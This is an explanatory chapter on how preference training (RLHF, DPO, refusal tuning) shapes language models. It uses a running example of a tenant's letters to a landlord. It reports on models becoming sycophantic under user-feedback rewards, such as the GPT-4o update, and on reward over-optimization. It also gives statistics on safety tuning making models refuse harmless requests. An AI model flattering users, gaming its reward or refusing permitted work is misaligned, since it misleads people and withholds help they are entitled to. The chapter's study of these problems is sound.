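log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = (q_A − q_B) + γ(l_A − l_B)

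Here q is the general quality of each chatbot, l is the length of its answer, and γ measures how much extra length sways the vote. Further terms can count headings, bullet points or bold text. Suppose chatbot A's answers are 200 tokens longer than B's, and A wins 60% of the votes between them, a log-odds of 0.41. If each extra 100 tokens adds 0.1 to the log-odds, length accounts for 0.2 of the 0.41, and A would win only about 55% of votes at equal length.

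The adjusted figure is not necessarily fairer. A longer answer may win because it contains something the reader needed, and the regression subtracts that advantage too. Stiennon and colleagues make the related point that the right length for a summary depends on how one trades brevity against coverage. A developer has to decide how much of the effect of length to treat as bias, because this can't be determined from the votes.

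The formatting of an answer can change while its ideas stay the same. In the samples that Fortier and colleagues published, models used more formatting, such as bold type, after the final stage of reinforcement learning, but their answers were otherwise close to paraphrases of their earlier ones. That stage used programs to check answers, so the extra formatting does not necessarily reflect a human preference for it.

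There is direct evidence that flattery raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a model that affirmed what users already believed with one that did not. In one study participants judged hypothetical situations, and in another they talked to the model themselves. In both studies, they rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% higher on average. They also trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity more, even though its answers could impair their judgement. The difference in ratings is modest, but training on such ratings would push a model towards flattery unless something else in the training opposed it.

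### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users saw what this can lead to when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

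According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

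This can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.68. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs signal counts for more than about 44%, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

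Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against these results, released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

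In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also pointed out that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can favour a style that a company and many of its users later reject. It is weaker evidence that the same people changed their minds, because the users in the trial and the users who complained may have been different people, and OpenAI published no figures on how many of each there were. The thumbs signal was also only one of several changes. The episode does not count against judgements of quality in general, since OpenAI's main reward signal had been limiting flattery, and the testers who had doubts were also making judgements. Those testers had spent more time with the model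 than a user who taps a button, and they were looking for different things.

### First impressions and later judgements

To see whether the same people change their minds, researchers have to ask them twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* did this:

 participants assessed a model's guidance when they received it and reflected on it again later, after a chance to act on it. The two judgements often did not match. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) suggests that immediate ratings may overestimate a model, because fluency and coherence are obvious at once and usefulness is not.

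An answer can also feel good without helping the person who receives it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a study in which people talked to AI models over a month. Models that sought a relationship with the user made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than models that avoided one, but this advantage shrank with repeated conversations. After the month, the researchers found no benefit for loneliness, social connection, depression and anxiety, or general wellbeing. They saw this as a possible waste of people's time rather than as direct harm. Ratings from the first conversations would still have been higher for the relationship-seeking models.

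*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which names the general problem, argues that developers rely too much on momentary preferences and should train for people's long-term wellbeing, including their ability to think for themselves and their relationships with others. This aim is reasonable but much harder to turn into training data. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, while the effects of advice can take weeks to appear, and by then many other things have influenced them. Someone also has to decide what counts as wellbeing, and users may disagree.

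A later judgement can also be unfair to an answer. The tenant might at first choose letter B because it opens with a compliment. A month later, the tenant would probably judge either letter by whether the deposit had arrived, so if the landlord ignores every letter, A would seem as bad as B.

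## Why following instructions does not make a model harmless

Letter D threatens the landlord with violence, so it harms someone who had no part in the conversation, whereas a flattering or long-winded letter mostly bothers the tenant who asked for it. D is a bad answer to the ordinary request considered so far. But if the tenant asks for a letter that will make the landlord afraid of getting hurt, D follows the instruction best, and training a model to follow instructions better makes D more likely.

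### When the requested answer is the one to avoid

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria because they are easy to remember and cover most of what people want, but expected conflicts between them. A model cannot fully help a user with a harmful plan and also protect the people the plan would hurt, so their description of helpfulness makes an exception for harmful tasks.

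The annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other does what the user asked and is better organized. The refusal ranked higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The annotators also marked each answer as harmful or harmless, which can't be determined from a ranking alone. For example, if a tenant gets two draft letters that both threaten the landlord, the milder one ranks higher for harmlessness even though both are harmful.

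A model that receives the request for a threat could write the threat, refuse in one sentence, refuse and explain why, or offer a firm letter that mentions the small claims court. Most people would probably rank the firm letter first, the refusals next, and the threat last. But a one-sentence refusal would be among the worst answers to the tenant's original request. The right rank of a refusal depends on the request, so a model has to recognize harmful requests as well as rank the answers to them.

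### Opposite lessons from two kinds of comparison

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For the helpfulness data, crowd workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from none to all.

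Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so these models must have learned something that was wrong for the other data. For example, if the more helpful answer to a harmful request is also the more harmful one in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge of helpfulness would pick the less harmful answer only 20% of the time.

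Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons worked for both, especially in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones and can then apply a different standard to each. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not hurt performance, so the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness does not come simply from teaching a model two things at once.

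In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) repeated the experiment with 54 small reward models trained on data that Bai and colleagues released. One of their tests was XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the right answer higher.

| Training comparisons | Harmful requests (refusal is right) | Harmless look-alikes (answering is right) |
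|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The models trained on only one kind of comparison were right about half the time, averaged over the two columns, which is no better than always refusing or always answering. Mixed training raised the average to 75%, which still leaves many mistakes. A larger reward model would probably make fewer mistakes, given what Bai and colleagues found about size.

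Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the neurons that were most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by about one point at most. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model into a mixed one. The two kinds of copying usually shifted the mixed model's results on harmlessness tests in opposite directions, but this pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tests, so the evidence that the aims compete for the same neurons comes mostly from the harmlessness tests.

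The claim that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool is less convincing. On a test whose worse answers are designed to look good, models trained only for harmlessness chose the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 23% for models trained only for helpfulness. But the harmlessness-only models also chose the better answer in only 18% of easy, ordinary comparisons. A model that tends to prefer the less impressive answer would produce both results.

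### InstructGPT and toxic text

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations and then on comparisons, so it was much better at following instructions than GPT-3. To see what this did to toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 openings of sentences, many of them already toxic, and had a program score the continuations from 0 to 1. Before each opening they put an instruction to be respectful, no instruction, or an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the largest models:

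| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and its average toxicity score was 16% lower. Without an instruction the advantage disappeared, and with the offensive instruction InstructGPT's score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. The gap between the scores under the respectful and offensive instructions was about 0.05 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT, so InstructGPT was about four times as responsive to the instruction, whether it called for respectful or offensive text.

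The model trained only on demonstrations was less toxic than GPT-3 under all three instructions. This is weak evidence that demonstrations are the safer method, because people who rated a sample of the texts also found this model's continuations fit the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect many of these continuations were very short or degenerate.

InstructGPT's obedience is consistent with its training data, which annotators labelled by putting helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. If a tenant had asked for a threatening letter, an annotator following this rule would probably have ranked one first. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the priority and told annotators that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. They were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about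 a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. The two sets of instructions could therefore lead annotators to rank the same pair of letters in opposite orders.

Ouyang and colleagues did not train the model to refuse, partly because toxic text can be useful, for example to someone building a filter for it, and because different applications carry different risks. They also warned that a model trained to refuse might start refusing innocent requests. They had stopped asking annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, because this took too much guessing about how people would use the answer.

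InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. These tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly the model divides its probability between them. The score is an entropy, which ranges from 0 bits for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split. On Winogender, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits and InstructGPT 0.737, about the entropy of a 79/21 split. On CrowS-Pairs, they averaged 0.410 and 0.413.

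When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT was more one-sided than GPT-3. Its choices had lower entropy on both Winogender (0.696 against 0.796 bits) and CrowS-Pairs (0.243 against 0.362 bits). But this measure counts any strong preference as bias, even one that goes against the stereotype. InstructGPT's preferences seemed stronger whether or not they were stereotypical, so the lower entropy does not establish that it had become more prejudiced.

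### A few hundred refusals

A developer can also teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. In 2023 many open models had no such examples in their fine-tuning data, and Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that several popular ones would readily comply with malicious requests. Some others had learned to refuse by accident. Vicuna, for instance, declined to explain how to kill someone because its training conversations came from ChatGPT.

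Bianchi and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general demonstrations plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. They took the harmful requests from an earlier collection of attempts to get harmful answers from a model and had GPT-3.5 write the responses, most of which were refusals. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made LLaMA substantially safer without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe requests that looked like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

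*Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated the experiment on newer base models with 1,000 refusals, just under 5% of the data. Llama-3-8B then responded safely to 93% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 95%. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 safe requests that look harmful, Llama answered only 59% and Qwen 34%.

Refusing is simple, which is partly why so few examples are enough. A refusal needs no knowledge of the subject, and almost the same sentence fits every harmful request. Bai and colleagues also saw this with reinforcement learning, where some of their early models advised users who expressed any displeasure to see a therapist. They concluded that the models had learned harmlessness too well and helpfulness not well enough, since a model can score well on harmful requests just by recognizing and declining them.

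The data that Bai and colleagues collected also made it hard for their model to learn anything better than excessive caution. Crowd workers had always picked the more harmful answer, in order to explore the models' weaknesses, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but rarely what an excellent reply looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain the problem with a harmful request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They reduced the excessive caution by using more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best answer in future.

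Refusal training may also not last. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) states that the effects of safety training are often fragile when developers fine-tune a model further.

### How harmless requests come to be refused

A demonstration of a refusal does not show which part of the request made refusing right. Suppose the word "threat" occurs in 200 of the harmful requests in a training set and in 2 of the ordinary ones. A model that refuses every request containing the word is right in 99% of these cases, so minimizing the loss does little to make it learn a subtler rule. It will then also refuse a tenant who asks what to do about a threat from the landlord.

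*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several benchmarks and studies in which models refused requests because of words that only looked unsafe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that stock phrases make this worse. Many safety datasets start every refusal with the same apology before giving the reason. Because the apology follows so many different harmful requests, the model may learn to associate it with their wording rather than their purpose.

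Refusals also spread to requests that the model represents similarly, by the mechanism Ren and Sutherland described. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that this similarity was high between harmful requests and their safe look-alikes before safety training and remained high throughout, so refusals of both types of request rose together. Even for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10% during the early and middle part of training.

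Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how much the harmless parts of a harmful request contribute to refusals. One example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with paid actors. Asking for help and making a video are both innocent, but they appear in the training data just before a refusal. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful element from each training request, then gave the harmless versions to a Llama 3 model that had already been trained not to refuse.

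Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary demonstrations made up four-fifths of the training loss, it still refused 71%. Rewording the requests loosely enough to lose some details lowered the refusal rate to 45%, as one would expect if the model refuses requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse.

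As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose training the model on the harmless versions, each paired with a helpful answer. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general demonstrations from Alpaca, using the same refusals in both cases. The table gives the share of requests the model refused.

| Requests | Before safety training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
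| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary chat requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Safe look-alikes (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

The model refused nearly all the school mathematics problems, which contain few alarming words, so such words cannot explain the refusals. It had apparently learned to refuse almost anything unlike its ordinary demonstrations. This is an extreme case, since a Qwen model given the same training refused 30% of the problems. The matched examples greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests, but not as much as the paper states. It says these refusals fell below their original level, yet its figures for chat requests and look-alikes remain three to four times that level. With the matched examples, the model also refused somewhat fewer of the harmful requests.

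Both this study and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* detect refusals of safe requests by searching for phrases typical of refusals. The method is easy to run, but it can count an answer that opens with an apology as a refusal and miss a polite evasion.

### Teaching the difference between requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes adding a step before refusal training. This step uses 500 harmful requests and 250 safe requests that resemble them, without any answers. It records the model's internal activity at a middle layer for each request, then adjusts the weights up to that layer so that this activity becomes more similar for requests of the same kind and less similar for requests of different kinds. The pairs that are hardest to tell apart have the most influence on the adjustment. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals follows. Because the model now represents the two kinds of request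 differently, the refusal training should have less effect on how it responds to safe requests.

| Base model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Look-alikes answered (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 72% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 34% → 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 59% → 85% |

In each cell, the number before the arrow is for refusal training alone and the number after it includes the extra step. With refusal training alone, Llama answered 85% to 94% of the look-alikes in three other sets, and the extra step raised those rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. Its rate on XSTest rose from 79% to 93%, but the extra step used look-alikes from XSTest, so that gain is weak evidence of how Llama handles new requests.

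The step made Llama worse on two measures. A judge model preferred Llama's answers with the step to those without it only 46% of the time, and accuracy on a set of science questions (OpenBookQA) fell from 45% to 39%. The smallest model's answers got slightly better, though.

The researchers also tried simply adding the XSTest look-alikes, paired with helpful answers, to the fine-tuning data. On OR-Bench, this made no difference for Llama, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34% to 53% and slightly lowered the smallest model's score. Xue and colleagues had much more success with about as many examples. One likely reason is that they made each harmless example from a harmful request in the same training set, so the two differed mainly in whether they were harmful. The studies also used different models and data mixtures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

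*Every Sample Counts* (2026) changes the training rule so that it sets a limit for each prompt as well as lowering the average loss. The probability of a refusal has to be high for every unsafe prompt and low for every safe one. On the first dataset, the limits did not carry over to new prompts, and the researchers switched to a much larger one with 330,000 labelled prompts and answers.

All these remedies depend on someone having judged which requests are harmful and which are not.

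### Written principles and reasoning about them

People don't have to make every such judgement themselves. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with an assistant trained on human comparisons only to be helpful, then uses feedback from an AI model to make it less harmful. The developers write a list of principles, and the AI model picks which of two answers better fits a given principle. Its choices become comparisons for preference training. A principle against intimidating people would favour the firm letter over letter D, and the model could apply it to thousands of other pairs without anyone reading the threats.

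Written principles are also easier to inspect and change than the habits of a group of annotators. A developer who decides the model has become too cautious can rewrite a principle and have the AI model relabel the pairs. But the principles still have to specify how much helpfulness to give up for safety, as OpenAI's instructions to its annotators did. An AI model can also misapply the principles on a large scale.

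In the more recent *STAR-S* (2026), a model reasons in writing about a set of safety rules before it replies. A second model checks these examples and keeps only those that refuse a harmful request or answer a harmless one. The developers fine-tune the original model on the reasoning and answers, use the new model to write more examples, and repeat.

Such reasoning could help when a single word makes an acceptable request look harmful. A tenant might ask for a letter that threatens the landlord with court action. A model that reacts to the word "threatens" would refuse, but one that reasons through a rule against intimidation could conclude that announcing a lawsuit is lawful and often sensible.

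The filter in *STAR-S* checks only whether the model was right to refuse or comply. If the tenant wants to threaten the landlord with a beating, a one-line refusal passes, and so does a refusal with an offer to write a firm letter instead. The offer would be much more useful to the tenant, who still needs the deposit back.

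## How training on comparisons ranks answers, and what it changed

Demonstrations do not record that letter A is better than letter B. An annotator can make that judgement quickly, but it is not text that a model can copy, so developers need another way to use it to adjust the model's probabilities. RLHF trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO is designed to achieve the same result without a separate reward model.

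### From choices to scores

Developers usually begin by sampling several answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model. The labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Stiennon and colleagues had their labellers compare two summaries of a Reddit post. Before reading the post, the labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because someone who has already read the post can miss an ambiguity in the summary. They then rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale.

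To turn these choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A difference of 1.1 means that A wins 75% of the time, and a difference of 2.2 means 90%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

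A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Its loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Training on comparisons also uses maximum likelihood, but the data are people's choices rather than their writing. If 75 of 100 annotators choose answer A over answer B, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's.

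Suppose the tenant's four letters end up with scores of 2 for A (short and correct), 1 for B (long and flattering), −1 for C (the wrong time limit) and −3 for D (the threat). Then 73% of people would choose A over B, 95% would choose A over C, and 99.3% would choose A over D. The gap between A and D is the widest because annotators almost always prefer A to D. The scores measure how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. If 99.3% of annotators also preferred a letter with a date at the top to the same letter without one, omitting the date would lower the score as much as the threat does.

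The formula also assumes that a single score for each letter can represent everyone's preferences. If 75% of people prefer one letter to a second, and 75% prefer the second to a third, the scores imply that 90% prefer the first to the third. Real groups may not follow this pattern. For example, if three equal groups of tenants rank three polite letters as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two-thirds prefer letter 1 to letter 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three letters the same score.

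Within these limits, reward models can respond to small differences that matter. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The fine-tuning loss, by contrast, can penalize a model as much for splitting probability between two synonyms as for splitting it between "30" and "90".

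The same tests showed that the reward model had learned to favour length more than the people it was meant to imitate did. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Each doubling of the number of comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings from some labellers and tested them on rankings from others. The models predicted 69.6% of the new labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose rankings they were trained on. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

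### From scores to probabilities

If a developer simply trained the model to get the highest score, it would write the same top-scoring letter every time. It would also drift towards unusual text on which the reward model had never been tested. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the fine-tuned model that training started from. Writing π for the model and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to maximize

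E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E is over answers that the model itself writes, and β sets the price of moving away. To find the best π, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the model and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. An ideally trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

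The table applies this to the four letters, treating them as the only possible answers.

| Letter | Reference probability | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and correct | 0.4 | 2 | 0.630 | 0.768 | 0.907 |
| B, long and flattering | 0.3 | 1 | 0.287 | 0.212 | 0.092 |
| C, wrong time limit | 0.2 | −1 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| D, threat of violence | 0.1 | −3 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

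At β = 1, the threat falls from one letter in ten to about one in 770, and the average reward rises from 0.60 to 1.72. Always writing A would raise the reward to 2, but subtracting the 0.92 penalty for moving that far leaves 1.08. The mixture in the table has a penalty of 0.38, which leaves 1.35.

A rare but terrible answer now lowers the average reward in proportion to how much worse it scores than the answer it replaces. Replacing 1% of letters like A with letters like D lowers the average by 0.05, while replacing them with letters like B lowers it by 0.01. If two letters differ only in saying "returned" or "repaid", and the reward model scores them equally, training leaves their relative probability unchanged. In this ideal case, training removes bad answers without narrowing the range of good ones. Real reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, which is one reason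 variety shrinks in practice.

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible letter, so developers approach the optimum by trial and error. The model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The program subtracts β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] from the score, and a reinforcement learning method such as PPO makes answers that scored better than expected more likely. This takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 days of processor time to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer this way.

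They also showed why the penalty matters by training several models with different values of β against an early reward model. Training with a strong penalty produced summaries that people liked better than before. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the two were negatively correlated.

### DPO and the term that pushes an answer down

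Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the trial and error. They took the formula for the ideal model and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the example with β = 1, ln(0.768/0.4) is 0.65 and ln(0.212/0.3) is −0.35. The difference is 1, which is exactly the difference between the rewards of A and B. A model's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference model, can therefore stand in for the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives a loss that a program can compute directly from a pair of answers. Here it is below the fine-tuning loss for the preferred answer:

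Fine-tuning: L = −log π(y₊ | x)

DPO: L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)])

The difference between the two is easiest to see in the direction in which each one moves the weights:

Fine-tuning: ∇ log π(y₊ | x)

DPO: βw × [∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)]

The subtracted term lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and fine-tuning has no such term. The factor w is the probability of the wrong choice under the current model's implied scores. It starts at 0.5, when the model is identical to the reference model, then falls to 0.25 once the preferred answer's score leads by 1.1 and to 0.05 once it leads by 3. DPO therefore learns mostly from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or gets right by only a small margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

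Suppose the rejected letter is a copy of the preferred one with "90" in place of "30". The tokens before the number are identical, so they cancel in the subtraction and the update starts at the number. Training on the correct letter as a demonstration would have spread the update over every word.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling a text's sentiment, summarizing and answering in dialogue. Its simplicity made it popular, especially for open models. But *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies in which DPO often did worse than RLHF, partly because DPO usually learns from answers collected in advance rather than from the model's current ones.

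### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers, not on how likely either of them is. Take A as the preferred letter and B as the rejected one, with β = 1:

| | A | B | All other letters | DPO loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| A rises, B falls | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.288 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.288 |

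The loss is the same in the last two rows, although in the last one the tenant is half as likely as before to get letter A. Letters outside the comparison, including C and D, have gone from 30% of the probability to 75%. Cho and colleagues point out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero can minimize the loss, whatever happens to the preferred answer.

Several groups had seen this happen in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reproduced it in about the simplest case possible. They first fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, then trained them on a single comparison between two one-word replies to a statement. In every setting, the preferred reply's probability fell by at least 0.21 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

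| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred reply | What rose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |

The first row is harmless, since "yes" means the same thing however it is capitalized. In the other two rows, training a model to choose between two ways of agreeing made it more likely to disagree, and training it to choose between two ways of refusing made it more likely to say yes. Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model represents words as lists of numbers. The update follows the difference between the two replies, so what "No" and "Never" have in common largely cancels, and the remainder can point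 towards a word with the opposite meaning.

Something similar happens with longer answers when the model represents the preferred and rejected versions almost alike. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented most of this drop.

This causes a problem for the pair of letters that differ only in "30" and "90". The comparison isolates the error, but the same sentences follow the number in both letters. The update makes those sentences more likely after "30" and less likely after "90". Because the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the decrease after "90" can also make the sentences less likely after "30". The two answers in a useful pair need to differ clearly in quality without being near copies of each other.

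One common repair adds the fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, but according to Cho and colleagues, the two are hard to balance. At common settings, the added loss pushes the preferred answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share grows during training. Their method, BDPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the current model and the reference model. This average cannot reach zero, so training cannot keep lowering the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely. If the reference model's weight is 50% and the loss falls at every step, the preferred answer keeps at least half of its original probability. In their tests, BDPO did better than the alternatives. But with a single pair of answers, its loss is lowest when the model always writes the preferred one, so BDPO does not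 preserve the careful mixture in the table of letters either.

Plain DPO also has a problem with pairs that only one person has judged. A single judgement looks like a 100% win rate, which under the Bradley–Terry formula requires an infinite gap between the two answers' scores. The loss on such a pair therefore never reaches its minimum, and the model can keep moving away from the reference model until the developer stops training.

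### Summaries of Reddit posts

A 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues did the most to establish preference training for language models. They used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, collected 64,832 comparisons, trained reward models on the comparisons, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned models against the reward models.

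Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the ones the authors had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, and 43% of the time for a fine-tuned model ten times as large. Both models had learned to imitate the authors' summaries, but only the smaller one, which was then trained on comparisons, wrote summaries that labellers usually preferred to them.

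This preference was partly due to length. The models trained on comparisons wrote summaries near the upper length limit, and longer summaries can include more information. Correcting for length, with a regression like the one described earlier for chatbot votes, lowered the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version was still preferred about 65% of the time. Labellers also gave its summaries the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, about twice the rate for the human-written ones. The largest improvement was in how much of the important information the summaries covered.

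The gains carried over to news articles, which the model had never been trained to summarize. It did almost as well on them as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter.

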